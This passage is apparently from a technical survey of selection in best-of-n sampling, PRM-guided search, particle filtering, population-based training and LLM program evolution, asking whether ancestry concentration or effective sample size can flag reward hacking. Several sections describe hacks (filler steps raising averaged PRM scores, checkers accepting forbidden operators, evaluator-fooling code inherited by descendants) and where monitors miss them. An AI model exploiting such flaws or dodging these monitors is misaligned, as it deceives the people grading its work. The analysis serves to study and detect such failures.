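where κ is the share of flawed answers in the pool. If one answer in 100 is flawed and ESS is 50, the chance of picking it is at most about 11%. If ESS is 1, the bound is 100% and gives no protection. Even at the maximum ESS, the chance is still κ, because gentler selection doesn't remove flawed answers from the pool.

ESS is much less useful as an alarm. Suppose 99 of 100 answers score 0 and one hack scores 5. ESS is 2.8 at a temperature of 1 and 97 at a temperature of 5, so it depends heavily on the designer's choice of temperature. A correct answer with a score of 5 would give the same values. A common hack can also look safer than a rare one. If ten of the 100 answers use the hack, ESS at a temperature of 1 rises from 2.8 to 11, while the chance of picking a hack rises from 60% to 94%.

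**Clusters of top-scoring answers.** A monitor could group answers by content and compare the highest scorers with the whole pool. If 30% of all answers are very long but 90% of the top 20 are, the reward model is favoring length or something correlated with it. This comparison could reveal a trick shared by unrelated answers, which a family tree cannot do. But correct answers to a math problem also form a cluster because they agree on the result, so someone still has to check whether the favored answers are right. The comparison also misses a hack that appears in only one answer, and best-of-n will select that answer if it scores highest.

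Independent answers to a prompt can begin with the same words just because the model often starts that way. Grouping answers by their openings therefore produces something that looks like a family tree, but shared openings show real descent only when the search itself keeps a partial answer and continues it in several ways, as in searches that select at every reasoning step. In best-of-n sampling, a monitor could still compare the openings of the top scorers with those of the whole pool to see whether the reward model favors an early choice of method. This comparison would miss a hack that appears late in answers with varied openings.

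### Repeated rounds create a genealogy

Best-of-n produces ancestry when its winners help produce the next round's answers. The simplest way to do this is to put the winner in the next prompt and ask for n improved versions. Every later answer then descends from the first round's winner, so ancestry measured from the first round is totally concentrated whether or not that winner was good.

Keeping several winners makes the tree more informative. Suppose a system keeps four answers, generates 25 revisions of each, and then keeps the four highest-scoring revisions. If the scores were random, all four would be revisions of the same answer only about 1.3% of the time. That outcome would be good evidence that those revisions share something that raises their scores, which could be a sound method or a hack.

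Developers can also train the model on its winning answers, as Beirami and colleagues note the developers of Llama 2 did. Ancestry then becomes much harder to define, because each new answer depends on model weights that thousands of winners have shaped. Dividing the credit equally among those winners would give a very large effective number of founders, even if most of them had used the same trick and the model had learned it.

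Selection pressure also builds up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose a model learns to imitate its own best-of-10 answers perfectly. The best of ten answers from the new model is then equivalent to the best of 100 from the original, and after a third round it is equivalent to the best of 1,000. The formula gives 1.4 nats for each round, or 4.2 in total, but the divergence from the original model is 5.9. A monitor that compares each model only with the one before it would underestimate this divergence.

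Developers can reduce the danger by collecting fresh human judgments and retraining the reward model between rounds. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning, which trains the model directly to earn higher scores. They assumed that each new reward model is as easy to exploit as the last and that the distances covered in each round add up. Under these assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final true reward by β·d·log k, where β comes from the corresponding curve for reinforcement learning. They left testing this to future work.

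## Step-by-step search guided by process reward models

Best-of-n sampling selects among complete answers, while other methods select as the language model is still writing. After each step of a math solution, these methods drop the partial solutions that score badly and continue the others in several ways, so the solutions form a family tree.

The scores usually come from a *process reward model* (PRM), which takes a problem and a partial solution and scores each step. Some searches instead use an *outcome value model* (OVM), which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Both scores are proxies for the true objective, a correct final answer.

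### Beam search, particle filtering and tree search

The simplest method is *step-level beam search*:

1. The language model writes K different first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the b highest.
3. The model writes K/b continuations of each survivor, which gives K candidates again.
4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until all b solutions are complete.

The founders are the b first steps that survive the first selection. The search never edits text that it has kept, so every descendant contains its founder word for word. If a founder contains a mistake, all its descendants inherit it, and they can recover only if a later step corrects it.

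Chance alone quickly concentrates ancestry in this tree. Suppose b is 8, K is 64, and the scores are random. Each candidate has 7 siblings among the other 63, so two survivors share a parent with probability 7/63, or 1/9. After ten more rounds, two survivors have different founders with probability (8/9)¹⁰, about 0.31, and the effective number of founders has dropped from 8 to about 1.4. So a nearly complete takeover by the end of a ten-step solution is unremarkable. If all eight survivors of a single round are siblings, that is much stronger evidence that they share something the PRM scores highly, good or bad, since random scores would produce this only about twice in a billion rounds.

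Particle filtering replaces beam search's fixed cutoff with random sampling weighted by the PRM's scores. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as the probability that a step is acceptable. Each particle is a partial solution that is extended one step at a time, and particles with higher scores are more likely to be kept. Low-scoring particles sometimes survive, which beam search never allows. Puri and colleagues argue that this makes the method less sensitive to errors in the reward model, because those errors affect the single highest-scoring solution more than they affect the broad range of solutions that score fairly well.

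They compared their filter with DVTS, a form of beam search that runs several independent subtrees. Families in different subtrees can't displace each other, so DVTS always ends with several founders, while one family can take over a particle filter. The particle filter was still more accurate in all eight comparisons, across four language models and two benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it solved 74.4% of the MATH-500 problems and DVTS solved 65.7%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), its lead was only one or two problems. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result is evidence against assuming that a search with more surviving founders is better.

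*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) keeps the whole tree instead of a fixed number of partial solutions. In each round it walks down from the problem statement, choosing one branch at every fork, and adds a new step at the end. It then estimates the value of that step, often by completing the solution, and updates the average value of every branch on the way back up. The usual rule chooses the branch with the highest

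average value + c · √(ln(visits to the fork) / visits to the branch)

where c sets how much the search explores. The second term rises for neglected branches, but only slowly. In a long run, the branches with lower averages receive a number of visits that grows roughly with the logarithm of the total, so almost all visits go to one branch even if its lead is small. An alarm based on the share of visits would go off in every long run, because MCTS aims to produce exactly this concentration.

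### Falling behind independent attempts

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with sampling the same number of independent solutions from the model. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. They trained their own OVMs and PRMs for two 7-billion-parameter models and generated eight continuations of each surviving partial solution.

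The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points, for the model DeepSeekMath 7B. The MATH benchmark grades its problems from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5.

| Problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
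| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, trained only on Levels 1–4 | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guidance helped when the search returned one solution but hurt when it returned 32. It generally hurt more on harder problems, and even more on a level left out of the training data.

Some of this deficit would appear even if the scores had no flaws. Independent sampling makes 32 separate attempts, but the 32 finished solutions of a beam search are related and tend to share mistakes. With 32 survivors and 256 candidates per round, random scores would leave fewer than four effective founders after ten rounds. Comparing beam search with the same search under random scores would separate the effect of relatedness from that of bad scores.

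Yu, Li and Wang checked directly whether the discarded partial solutions were valid. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one completion reached the right answer, out of 4 for grade-school problems and 16 for MATH. Among failed OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates, 77% to 89% were selection failures, depending on the model and the problems. In these, the search had produced a valid partial solution and then discarded every valid one. In the rest, the language model had failed to produce a valid candidate at some step. The labels are imperfect, since a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck and a good one can fail in every completion, but selection failures were more than three times as common as the rest.

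They also tried selecting survivors more randomly, drawing them with the same weights as soft best-of-n and checking how often at least one valid candidate survived. At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, so selection is almost uniformly random. This kept a valid candidate more often than choosing the top scorers did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on the Level 5 problems excluded from the training data, probably because the top scorers resemble each other and are often wrong together. The test covered individual selection steps, so it doesn't show how many more problems a complete search would solve.

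More elaborate searches have had similar problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested several PRM-guided methods, including MCTS and beam search, on 23 problems. None beat best-of-n, although they used more compute. The paper attributes this partly to PRM scores becoming less reliable deeper into a solution. Best-of-n avoids this problem by scoring only finished solutions.

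### How random errors win

A PRM can mislead a search even if it has no consistent flaw. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, call a partial solution *viable* if it can still lead to the right answer. They model the PRM's score for each candidate as its true value plus a bounded bias and a random error drawn independently from a normal distribution. They start with greedy search, which keeps only the top-scoring candidate at each step and therefore fails as soon as a non-viable candidate outscores every viable one.

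Their theorem gives a minimum for the chance of this failure. For any cutoff,

chance of failure ≥ P(no viable candidate's error exceeds the cutoff) × P(at least one non-viable candidate's error exceeds the cutoff plus the gap)

The gap is the largest lead any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the random errors are added. The inequality holds for every cutoff, so the tightest bound comes from the cutoff that maximizes the right-hand side.

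Suppose one of 16 candidates is viable and the gap equals one standard deviation of the random error. The chance of failure is then at least 49%. With 63 non-viable candidates instead of 15, it is at least 72%. With 15 non-viable candidates and a gap of three standard deviations, the bound falls to about 5%. This is a form of the winner's curse, which Joo and Klabjan call an extreme-value effect. The largest error among the non-viable candidates matters more than the typical one. Adding candidates can help because one is more likely to be viable, but it also gives the non-viable ones more chances of a large error.

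The risks compound with depth because greedy search can't backtrack. If each of 20 steps carries at least a 5% chance of losing the last viable candidate, at most 36% of searches still have one at the end. Joo and Klabjan assume that errors shrink as a solution gets longer, which conflicts with the finding in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. Their bound for a single step holds either way, because it depends only on the size of the errors at that step.

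A beam of width w loses every viable candidate only if at least w non-viable ones outscore them all in the same round, so a wider beam is less likely to lose them all. If each of 15 non-viable candidates independently has a 10% chance of outscoring every viable one, a beam of width 1 loses all the viable candidates 79% of the time, while a beam of width 4 does so only about 6% of the time.

This protection depends on the errors being independent, and siblings share nearly all their text. If the PRM overrates a passage that four siblings have in common, it is likely to overrate all four. If each sibling has a 10% chance of clearing the bar, the chance that all four clear it is 10% when their errors are identical and 0.01% when they are independent. Independent errors also tend to fill the beam with candidates from several families, while an error in shared text fills it with one family. A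 sudden takeover in beam search therefore points to something the family has in common and is unlikely to result from random errors in individual candidates' scores.

### Penalizing similar survivors

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin search*, allows for shared errors by assuming that similar partial solutions have similar errors. Under this assumption, they work out the largest total error that a set of survivors could have and subtract it from the set's total score. The search then keeps the set with the highest value of

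total score − B · √(sum of all pairwise similarities)

where B reflects how large the errors might be. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the sum includes each candidate's similarity to itself and counts every pair twice. Four candidates with nothing in common have a sum of 4, so the penalty is 2B. Four identical candidates have a sum of 16 and a penalty of 4B. A group of near-copies therefore needs a larger lead in score to fill the beam.

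Maximin search measures similarity using the PRM's internal representation of each partial solution, so it doesn't use the family tree. It penalizes unrelated candidates with similar representations as much as siblings. Joo and Klabjan proved that the penalty breaks up a beam of similar non-viable candidates if the best viable candidate is less similar to the others and trails the lowest-scoring survivor by only a small margin. If an error gives the non-viable group a large lead, it can still fill the beam.

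They tested the method with two small language models, four math benchmarks and two search budgets. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 combinations. They report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, but averages calculated from their published results are lower, between 3% and 28% depending on the model and budget. Most of the improvement comes from AIME, where solving a few more problems makes a large relative difference. In one case, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a relative gain of 88% but only about two more problems out of 30. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the gains were between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

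In another test, on 100 problems, they added random noise to the PRM's scores. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the accuracy of beam search by 12.7% and that of maximin search by only 1.4%. This is good evidence that maximin search is robust to random errors. The test doesn't show whether it is robust to a consistent flaw in the PRM, because the noise didn't depend on what the solutions contained.

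### Overconfident early scores

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu et al., 2025) provides the closest evidence for a warning sign based on concentration. The first steps of a solution usually reveal little about whether it will succeed, so their scores should be moderate and similar. Giannone and colleagues took partial solutions 1,000 tokens long and estimated each one's chance of success by completing it many times. The PRM's scores were consistently too high.

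A PRM's overconfidence does harm when it creates large differences between early scores that later steps don't confirm. A few partial solutions then receive most of the weight, and resampling copies them and drops the others before later steps can show whether they were good. Overconfidence does no harm if it affects every candidate equally. If the PRM doubled every score, the normalized weights would stay the same.

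*Entropic particle filtering* uses the effective sample size (ESS) to detect this. After each step in the first half of a run, it divides ESS by the number of particles, N. If the result is below 0.5, it makes the next selection more random by setting

temperature = (1 − t/T) / (ESS/N)

where t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. It then raises each score to the power 1/temperature before calculating the weights. A lower ESS leads to a higher temperature and flatter weights. The effect fades as t approaches T, and the temperature never goes below 1, which is ordinary particle filtering.

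For example, suppose four partial solutions have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The first has 82% of the weight, and ESS is about 1.5, or 37% of the maximum. If this happens a tenth of the way through the run, the rule sets the temperature to about 2.5. This lowers the first solution's weight to 49% and raises ESS to about 3. On average, the first solution then gets about two of the four places in the next round, instead of more than three.

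The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of ordinary and entropic particle filtering. The language models are versions of Qwen, with sizes given in billions of parameters. Some rows average accuracy over budgets of 2 to 32 particles, either equally or with more weight on small budgets.

| Test | Ordinary | Entropic |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 60.2 | 66.4 |
| AIME 2025, 7B, equal average | 19.8 | 25.1 |
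| AIME 2025, 1.7B, up to 12,000 tokens | 26.6 | 38.9 |
| AIME 2025, 1.7B, up to 4,000 tokens | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| AIME 2024, 7B, equal average | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| AIME 2024, 7B, small-budget average | 18.1 | 16.1 |
| AIME 2024, 1.5B, small-budget average | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 96.2 | 95.8 |

The entropic version is behind in five of these eight rows because the table includes most of its losses. Across all of Giannone and colleagues' main results, it won about three-quarters of the comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, and never lost by much more than two percentage points. They say its advantage is greatest with few particles, but it was behind in both small-budget averages in the table. The two rows for the 1.7B model suggest that the method also needs room for long solutions. Ordinary particle filtering tended to settle on shorter answers, so some of the entropic version's gain may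 come simply from longer solutions.

### What a low effective sample size indicates

Giannone and colleagues also report a strong correlation between ESS and success on AIME 2025, with low-ESS searches tending to fail. This seems to support using low ESS as a warning sign, but there are several reasons for caution.

The comparison doesn't control for problem difficulty, which could produce the correlation by itself. On an easy problem, most partial solutions are sound and receive similar high scores, so ESS is high and the final answer is usually right. On a hard problem, a few partial solutions look promising and the rest don't, so ESS is low and the answer is usually wrong. ESS would then predict success even if uneven weights did no harm. A better test would be to run the same problem many times and check whether runs with low ESS fail more often.

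The experiments with entropic filtering are stronger evidence because they changed the weights and compared accuracy on the same problems. They show that flattening the early weights often helps, but not that a low ESS in a particular run means the run is going wrong.

ESS also fails to track ancestry. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) describes path degeneracy in a related method for sampling solutions and calls it *lineage collapse*. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) points out the mismatch between ancestral diversity and ESS in diffusion language models, which refine blocks of text instead of writing one word at a time.

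The mismatch can be large. Suppose that at every step, 17 of 32 particles share all the weight equally. ESS is 17, just over half of N, so the entropic rule never acts. Under systematic resampling, which Giannone and colleagues use, 15 of the 17 get two copies and the other two get one. Two randomly chosen new particles then have about a 3% chance of sharing a parent. After 100 steps (their searches could run for up to 300), about 95% of pairs share a founder, even if no family ever had a lasting advantage.

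The opposite mismatch can occur once a family with an exploit has taken over. Its members may all receive similarly high scores, which pushes ESS back towards its maximum. Someone monitoring only ESS would see a brief dip during the takeover and then an apparently healthy search, even though a measure of ancestry would still show the concentration.

### Premature commitment and systematic flaws

A search can collapse early because it commits to a partial solution that got a high score by chance, or because it exploits a feature that raises the score wherever it appears. Even a reliable sign of early collapse would therefore not be a reliable sign of reward hacking. Joo and Klabjan use "reward hacking" for selection errors that random noise can cause, but chance errors and exploitation produce different evidence and need different remedies.

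Proxy scores help distinguish a search that settled too early from one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. In Giannone and colleagues' experiments, entropic filtering had lower average step scores than ordinary filtering for the first 50 to 60 steps, but then found higher-scoring partial solutions and ended with better answers. Ordinary filtering therefore failed partly because it maximized the proxy poorly, settling on a mediocre solution and losing the alternatives. A search that exploits a flaw would instead have a high proxy score and a wrong answer.

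Rewarding padding is an example of a systematic flaw. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that language models can exploit PRMs by adding wordy steps with little content. Whether this works depends partly on how the search combines the step scores. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the third contains a mistake. The average is 0.7. Adding three harmless filler steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.8 without fixing the mistake. The minimum stays at 0.3, so the padding doesn't help if the search uses the minimum. Joo and Klabjan's experiments used the average.

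Keeping more families alive protects against random errors because the PRM is unlikely to overrate all of them by chance. It protects much less against padding, since the language model can write filler in any family. If solutions in all eight families are padded, the effective number of founders can stay at eight while the search exploits the PRM. A rare exploit is more likely to produce a takeover, because the first family to find it gains a large lead before the others find it. The family tree is therefore most useful for detecting exploits that the language model seldom produces.

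Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce the harm from overconfidence but can't correct a consistently inaccurate signal. They also tested an extension that looks one step ahead, scores the result and adjusts the weights before resampling. It improved accuracy in most of their tests, but the extra score comes from the same PRM, so it shares any flaw that affects every step.

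Researchers can look for systematic flaws without running a search. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes tests of whether a PRM lowers its score when someone corrupts the logic of a solution, and whether specially chosen strings of text can raise the score of an invalid one. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) optimizes solutions against a fixed PRM, confirms that their correctness has changed, and checks whether their scores have gone up. A simpler check is to run the search on the same problem several times with different random seeds. Chance errors should produce winning families that have little in common across runs, so if the same kind of wrong step wins every time, the PRM probably has a systematic flaw, whether or not any single run ended with a concentrated tree.

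## Population-based training: successful runs with a single founder

*Population-based training* (PBT) copies and selects whole neural networks while they are still learning. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and showed the full family trees of two runs. In each tree, all the final networks descend from a single initial network. PBT beat its baselines in these experiments, so a single founder didn't mean that the search had failed. Having a single founder may not have meant much, because random copying would often have led to one too.

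### Training, copying and perturbing

A network's *weights* are the numbers it learns. Its *hyperparameters* are settings that control the learning, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers often fix the hyperparameters in advance and start again if the result is poor. PBT adjusts them during a single run by training many networks in parallel and repeating four steps:

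1. **Train.** Each network trains for a while with its own hyperparameters.
2. **Evaluate.** PBT scores each network.
3. **Copy.** PBT overwrites low-scoring networks with the weights and hyperparameters of better ones.
4. **Perturb.** PBT changes the copied hyperparameters at random, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

A common rule for the third step is *truncation selection*, in which each network in the bottom 20% becomes a copy of a random network from the top 20%. The rest continue training undisturbed.

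Designers can choose which networks to copy using a metric that they can't train on directly, because copying works with any numerical score, while training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, model the copying step as a random draw in which a network's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^score. This is the resampling step of a particle filter, with e^score as each particle's weight. A copy keeps everything its parent learned until further training changes it.

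### Selecting on one score and reporting another

One of the two trees comes from a run that trained a population of 45 generative adversarial networks (GANs) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones.

Jaderberg and colleagues selected on a version of the *Inception score*. To calculate it, a classifier assigns label probabilities to each generated image, and then

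score = e^(average KL divergence between one image's label probabilities and the average label probabilities)

The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary from image to image. With ten classes, the maximum is 10.

The researchers selected GANs using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They reported results using the standard classifier, trained on the 1,000 classes of the larger ImageNet collection, because selecting on the reported score could have overfitted it. The best baseline GAN scored 6.39 with the selection classifier and 6.45 with the reporting classifier, while the best GAN from PBT scored 6.80 and 6.89. If PBT had mainly exploited quirks of the CIFAR-10 classifier, the reporting score should have risen less than the selection score, but it rose slightly more.

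The two classifiers behave differently. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) found that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was confident about all its training images, while the ImageNet classifier was much more confident about some of them than others. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) lists "moving van" and "milk can" among the ImageNet classifier's ten most common labels for CIFAR-10 images. A trick that depends on one classifier's mistakes might therefore fail on the other.

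But both scores use the same formula, so they fail to detect the same flaws. A generator that produced only one convincing image per class could score close to 10 on both. Barratt and Sharma also note that a generator could score extremely well by memorizing training images. The reporting score is good evidence against a narrow exploit of one classifier, but weak evidence that the images were better in ways the formula ignores.

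In their translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues changed the data instead. They selected on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches reference translations, and then measured BLEU on different sentences. PBT gained 0.52 points on the selection set and 0.35 on the test set, so some of the improvement carried over to new sentences. A flaw in BLEU, however, would have affected both results.

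### What random rankings would produce

Jaderberg and colleagues note that copying can only reduce the number of founders, so a run should eventually end with one. They don't calculate how long this would take by chance. For the GAN run, the neutral baseline follows from the copying rule. Suppose PBT ranks the 45 networks at random in every round, and the bottom nine each copy one of the top nine. The pairs that share a parent are:

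- **Each copy and the network it came from.** There are nine such pairs.
- **Two copies of the same network.** The nine copies form 36 pairs, and each has a 1/9 chance of sharing a parent, so the average is four.

That makes 13 of the 990 possible pairs, or 1.3% per round. At that rate, the most recent common ancestor of two networks is about 76 rounds back on average. Under the Kingman coalescent, the approximation used earlier for particle filters, the whole population's common ancestor is 2(1 − 1/45) times as far back, or about 150 rounds. The run lasted one million training steps with a chance to copy every 5,000, so it had 200 rounds.

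| Rounds | Chance that two networks share a founder | Effective founders (approximate) | Chance that only one founder remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 4.0 | under 1% |
| 50 | 48% | 2.0 | 3% |
| 100 | 73% | 1.4 | 31% |
| 150 | 86% | 1.2 | 61% |
| 200 | 93% | 1.1 | 79% |

So even with meaningless scores, about four in five runs of this length would end with a single founder.

Jaderberg and colleagues also observed that rich sub-populations survived for a long time in both trees, which they took as a sign that PBT had explored several promising solutions. That may be right, but sub-populations can also last a long time by chance. If rankings were random, the GAN population would spend an average of about 76 rounds with exactly two surviving families.

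The Kingman approximation ignores that up to nine lineages can merge in a real round, but this has little effect on the total time. The model's assumption of synchronous rounds matters more, because PBT lets each network check the rankings on its own schedule. If networks update one at a time and each update uses a fresh random ranking, the copies come from a wider range of parents. The average time to a single founder then rises to about 215 rounds, but 55% of runs would still have one after 200, so a single founder remains unremarkable.

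Scores in the real run improved at first, so the early rankings weren't random. But Jaderberg and colleagues report that the scores leveled off about halfway through, so much of the ranking in the last 100 rounds may have been noise.

The baseline also depends on the copying rule. The experiments also used a *binary tournament*, in which each network compares its score with that of one random other network and copies that network if it scored higher. With random scores, this replaces about half the population per round, and the average time to a single founder falls to about 86 rounds.

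The role of chance is harder to assess in the other tree, which comes from agents playing Atari games. Jaderberg and colleagues ran populations of 10 to 80 of these agents for 250 million steps. Their reinforcement learning agents could copy every 1 to 10 million steps, which allows 25 to 250 rounds of copying. With 80 agents, random rankings would take about 266 rounds on average to leave one founder. A single founder after 250 rounds would therefore be unsurprising, but after 25 rounds it would be strong evidence of selection.

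A family with a decisive advantage takes over much faster than one that spreads by chance. Suppose one of the 45 GANs and all its descendants always ranked above the others. The family would double each round on average until it filled the top nine places, then gain nine members per round. It would grow from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 25, 34, 43 and 45 members, taking over the population in about eight rounds. The speed of a takeover can therefore reveal strong selection even when the final founder count can't.

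### Diversity collapse and hyperparameter collapse

PBT can do badly in long runs. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) compared PBT with random search, which trains the same number of networks with fixed random hyperparameters and no copying. They trained 32 agents to control simulated robots. In PBT, the bottom quarter copied the top quarter every million steps. The table gives the reward of the best agent, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

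| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

PBT was ahead on three of the five tasks after 50 million steps but behind on four after a billion. On Walker2D, it barely improved between those two points.

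Doulazmi and colleagues describe two causes. In *hyperparameter collapse*, selection favors settings that improve performance immediately. Lowering the learning rate usually helps a network refine what it already does, so networks with low rates win the next comparison but are then less able to find anything better. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) had already identified this greediness, noting that good hand-designed schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run. In *diversity collapse*, repeated copying fills the population with similar agents stuck near the same mediocre solution, such as running on one leg in the Humanoid task.

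To study diversity collapse separately from hyperparameter collapse, one experiment gave all 32 agents the same fixed hyperparameters and let PBT copy only the weights. It compared them with 32 independent agents that had the same settings. Copying helped on HalfCheetah and Walker2D because it spread the weights from lucky training runs. On other tasks, PBT fell behind the independent agents, even though hyperparameter collapse was impossible.

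This is good evidence that copying itself can do harm, but Doulazmi and colleagues inferred the loss of diversity from the rewards and didn't count surviving founders. Counting them would probably have been little help, because almost every PBT run should have ended with a single founder, whether it went well or badly. With their copying rule, random rankings would leave one founder after about 84 rounds on average, and each run had 1,000. A control that copied random agents at the same rate would help show how much of the harm came from relatedness and how much from favoring short-term gains.

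Like the particle filters that settled too early on one line of reasoning, PBT ended with a lower value of the reward it selected on, so these failures weren't reward hacking. Current reward poorly predicted which agent would have the highest reward later.

Their remedy divides the agents into four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Slow groups give agents time to improve before weak ones are replaced, while fast groups exploit quick gains. Weak agents in one group can also copy the weights of better agents in another, but a slow group never copies a fast group's hyperparameters. This version had the highest reward on all five tasks after a billion steps, including 9,545 on Walker2D. It also did better than four groups with no exchange between them, so keeping families completely separate was not the best protection.

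Concentrating ancestry faster than ordinary population-based training (PBT) doesn't always hurt. In *Genealogical Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Scardigli, Fournier and colleagues (2021) kept only the best few models in each round and made several copies of each. In one image-classification experiment with 36 models, six parents had six children each, so two randomly chosen models had a one-in-seven chance of sharing a parent in each round. The method was still more accurate than ordinary PBT on test images that it hadn't used for selection.

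### Selection among language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied PBT to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. In their main experiments, they trained eight copies of a model in parallel, with different random seeds and, for some, different initial hyperparameters. These eight copies are the natural choice of founders.

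Because copying language models too often reduces diversity, and their scores are noisy, Xu and colleagues made replacement harder than in ordinary PBT. Only the two lowest-scoring models of the eight are normally eligible for any change. What happens next depends on how far a model trails the best one:

- **Large gap.** If the gap is more than 5% of the best score and more than the standard deviation of the scores, the model receives the weights of a stronger one, along with a mixture of both models' hyperparameters, which PBT then perturbs.
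- **Moderate gap.** If the gap is more than 2% of the best score and more than a tenth of the standard deviation, only the hyperparameters change.
- **Small gap.** The model continues unchanged.

Even with these thresholds, a model could be replaced by chance. On a set of logic puzzles called Enigmata, each validation score came from 229 puzzles answered twice. If all eight models were truly 78% accurate and every answer were independent, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The best and worst would then differ by about 5.5 points on average, while the threshold for replacement would be only about 4 points. The real noise was probably smaller because all the models answered the same puzzles, but some replacements could still have been due to chance.

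The eight-model Enigmata run made 82 replacements. If each had copied one randomly chosen current model over another, it would have taken 49 replacements on average for all eight models to descend from one founder. Xu and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best model in a larger run, but they don't report how many founders still had descendants. Their method can also replace a model with a saved earlier one that scored at least as well as the current best. This can bring back a founder's line after all its current models have been replaced, so the number of surviving founders can rise as well as fall.

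Xu and colleagues used validation tasks for selection and reported results on separate test tasks. On Enigmata, population-based training reached an average test accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 75.4% for eight independent training runs using the same computing budget. On Nemotron, a mixture of math, programming and other tasks, it reached 60.6%, compared with 49.3% for the independent runs. The gains therefore did not come only from overfitting the validation tasks.

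Part of the Nemotron gain may have come from changes to the *temperature* used in evaluation, which PBT could also adjust. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. With it fixed, accuracy was 58.6%, so most of the gain remained.

The test tasks offer less protection against a flawed checker, because the same checkers graded training, validation and test answers. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues found that the checkers for two arithmetic puzzles accepted operators that the rules forbid, which they say enabled reward hacking. They fixed this and many other errors. If they hadn't, a model that learned to use the forbidden operators could have scored higher on all three sets of tasks, and PBT could have replaced its competitors with copies of it. The takeover would then have looked like a real improvement, even on the test tasks.

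## Program evolution with language models: how a hack passes to descendants

Population-based training copies a network's weights exactly, and further training then changes them gradually. In program evolution, a language model produces the child by editing its parent's code, and it may change a single number or rewrite the whole file. Any code the model leaves alone passes to the child unchanged, so code that fools the evaluator can persist while the search keeps selecting programs that contain it as parents.

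### How archives and islands shape the tree

Most of these systems are *elitist*, which means that a program stays in the pool until a higher-scoring one takes its place. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe the version in OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve:

1. **Archive.** Each island keeps its programs in a grid. One axis is the program's length, and the other is how much its code differs from other programs. Each cell holds one program, and a newcomer can enter an occupied cell only with a higher score.
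2. **Parents.** The system favors parents with high scores and parents that are recent. It shows the language model the parent's code along with three to five other programs from the archive.
3. **Migration.** The islands form a ring. At regular intervals, each one passes some of its programs to a neighbor.

The grid protects honest programs from a hack, because the hack can displace only the program in its own cell. But the search may rarely pick the protected programs as parents. An archive can therefore contain many families while nearly all the new programs come from one, so a monitor should measure ancestry among recent births as well as in the archive. The recorded tree can also miss some ancestry, because it lists only the parent and the language model can copy code from the other programs in the prompt.

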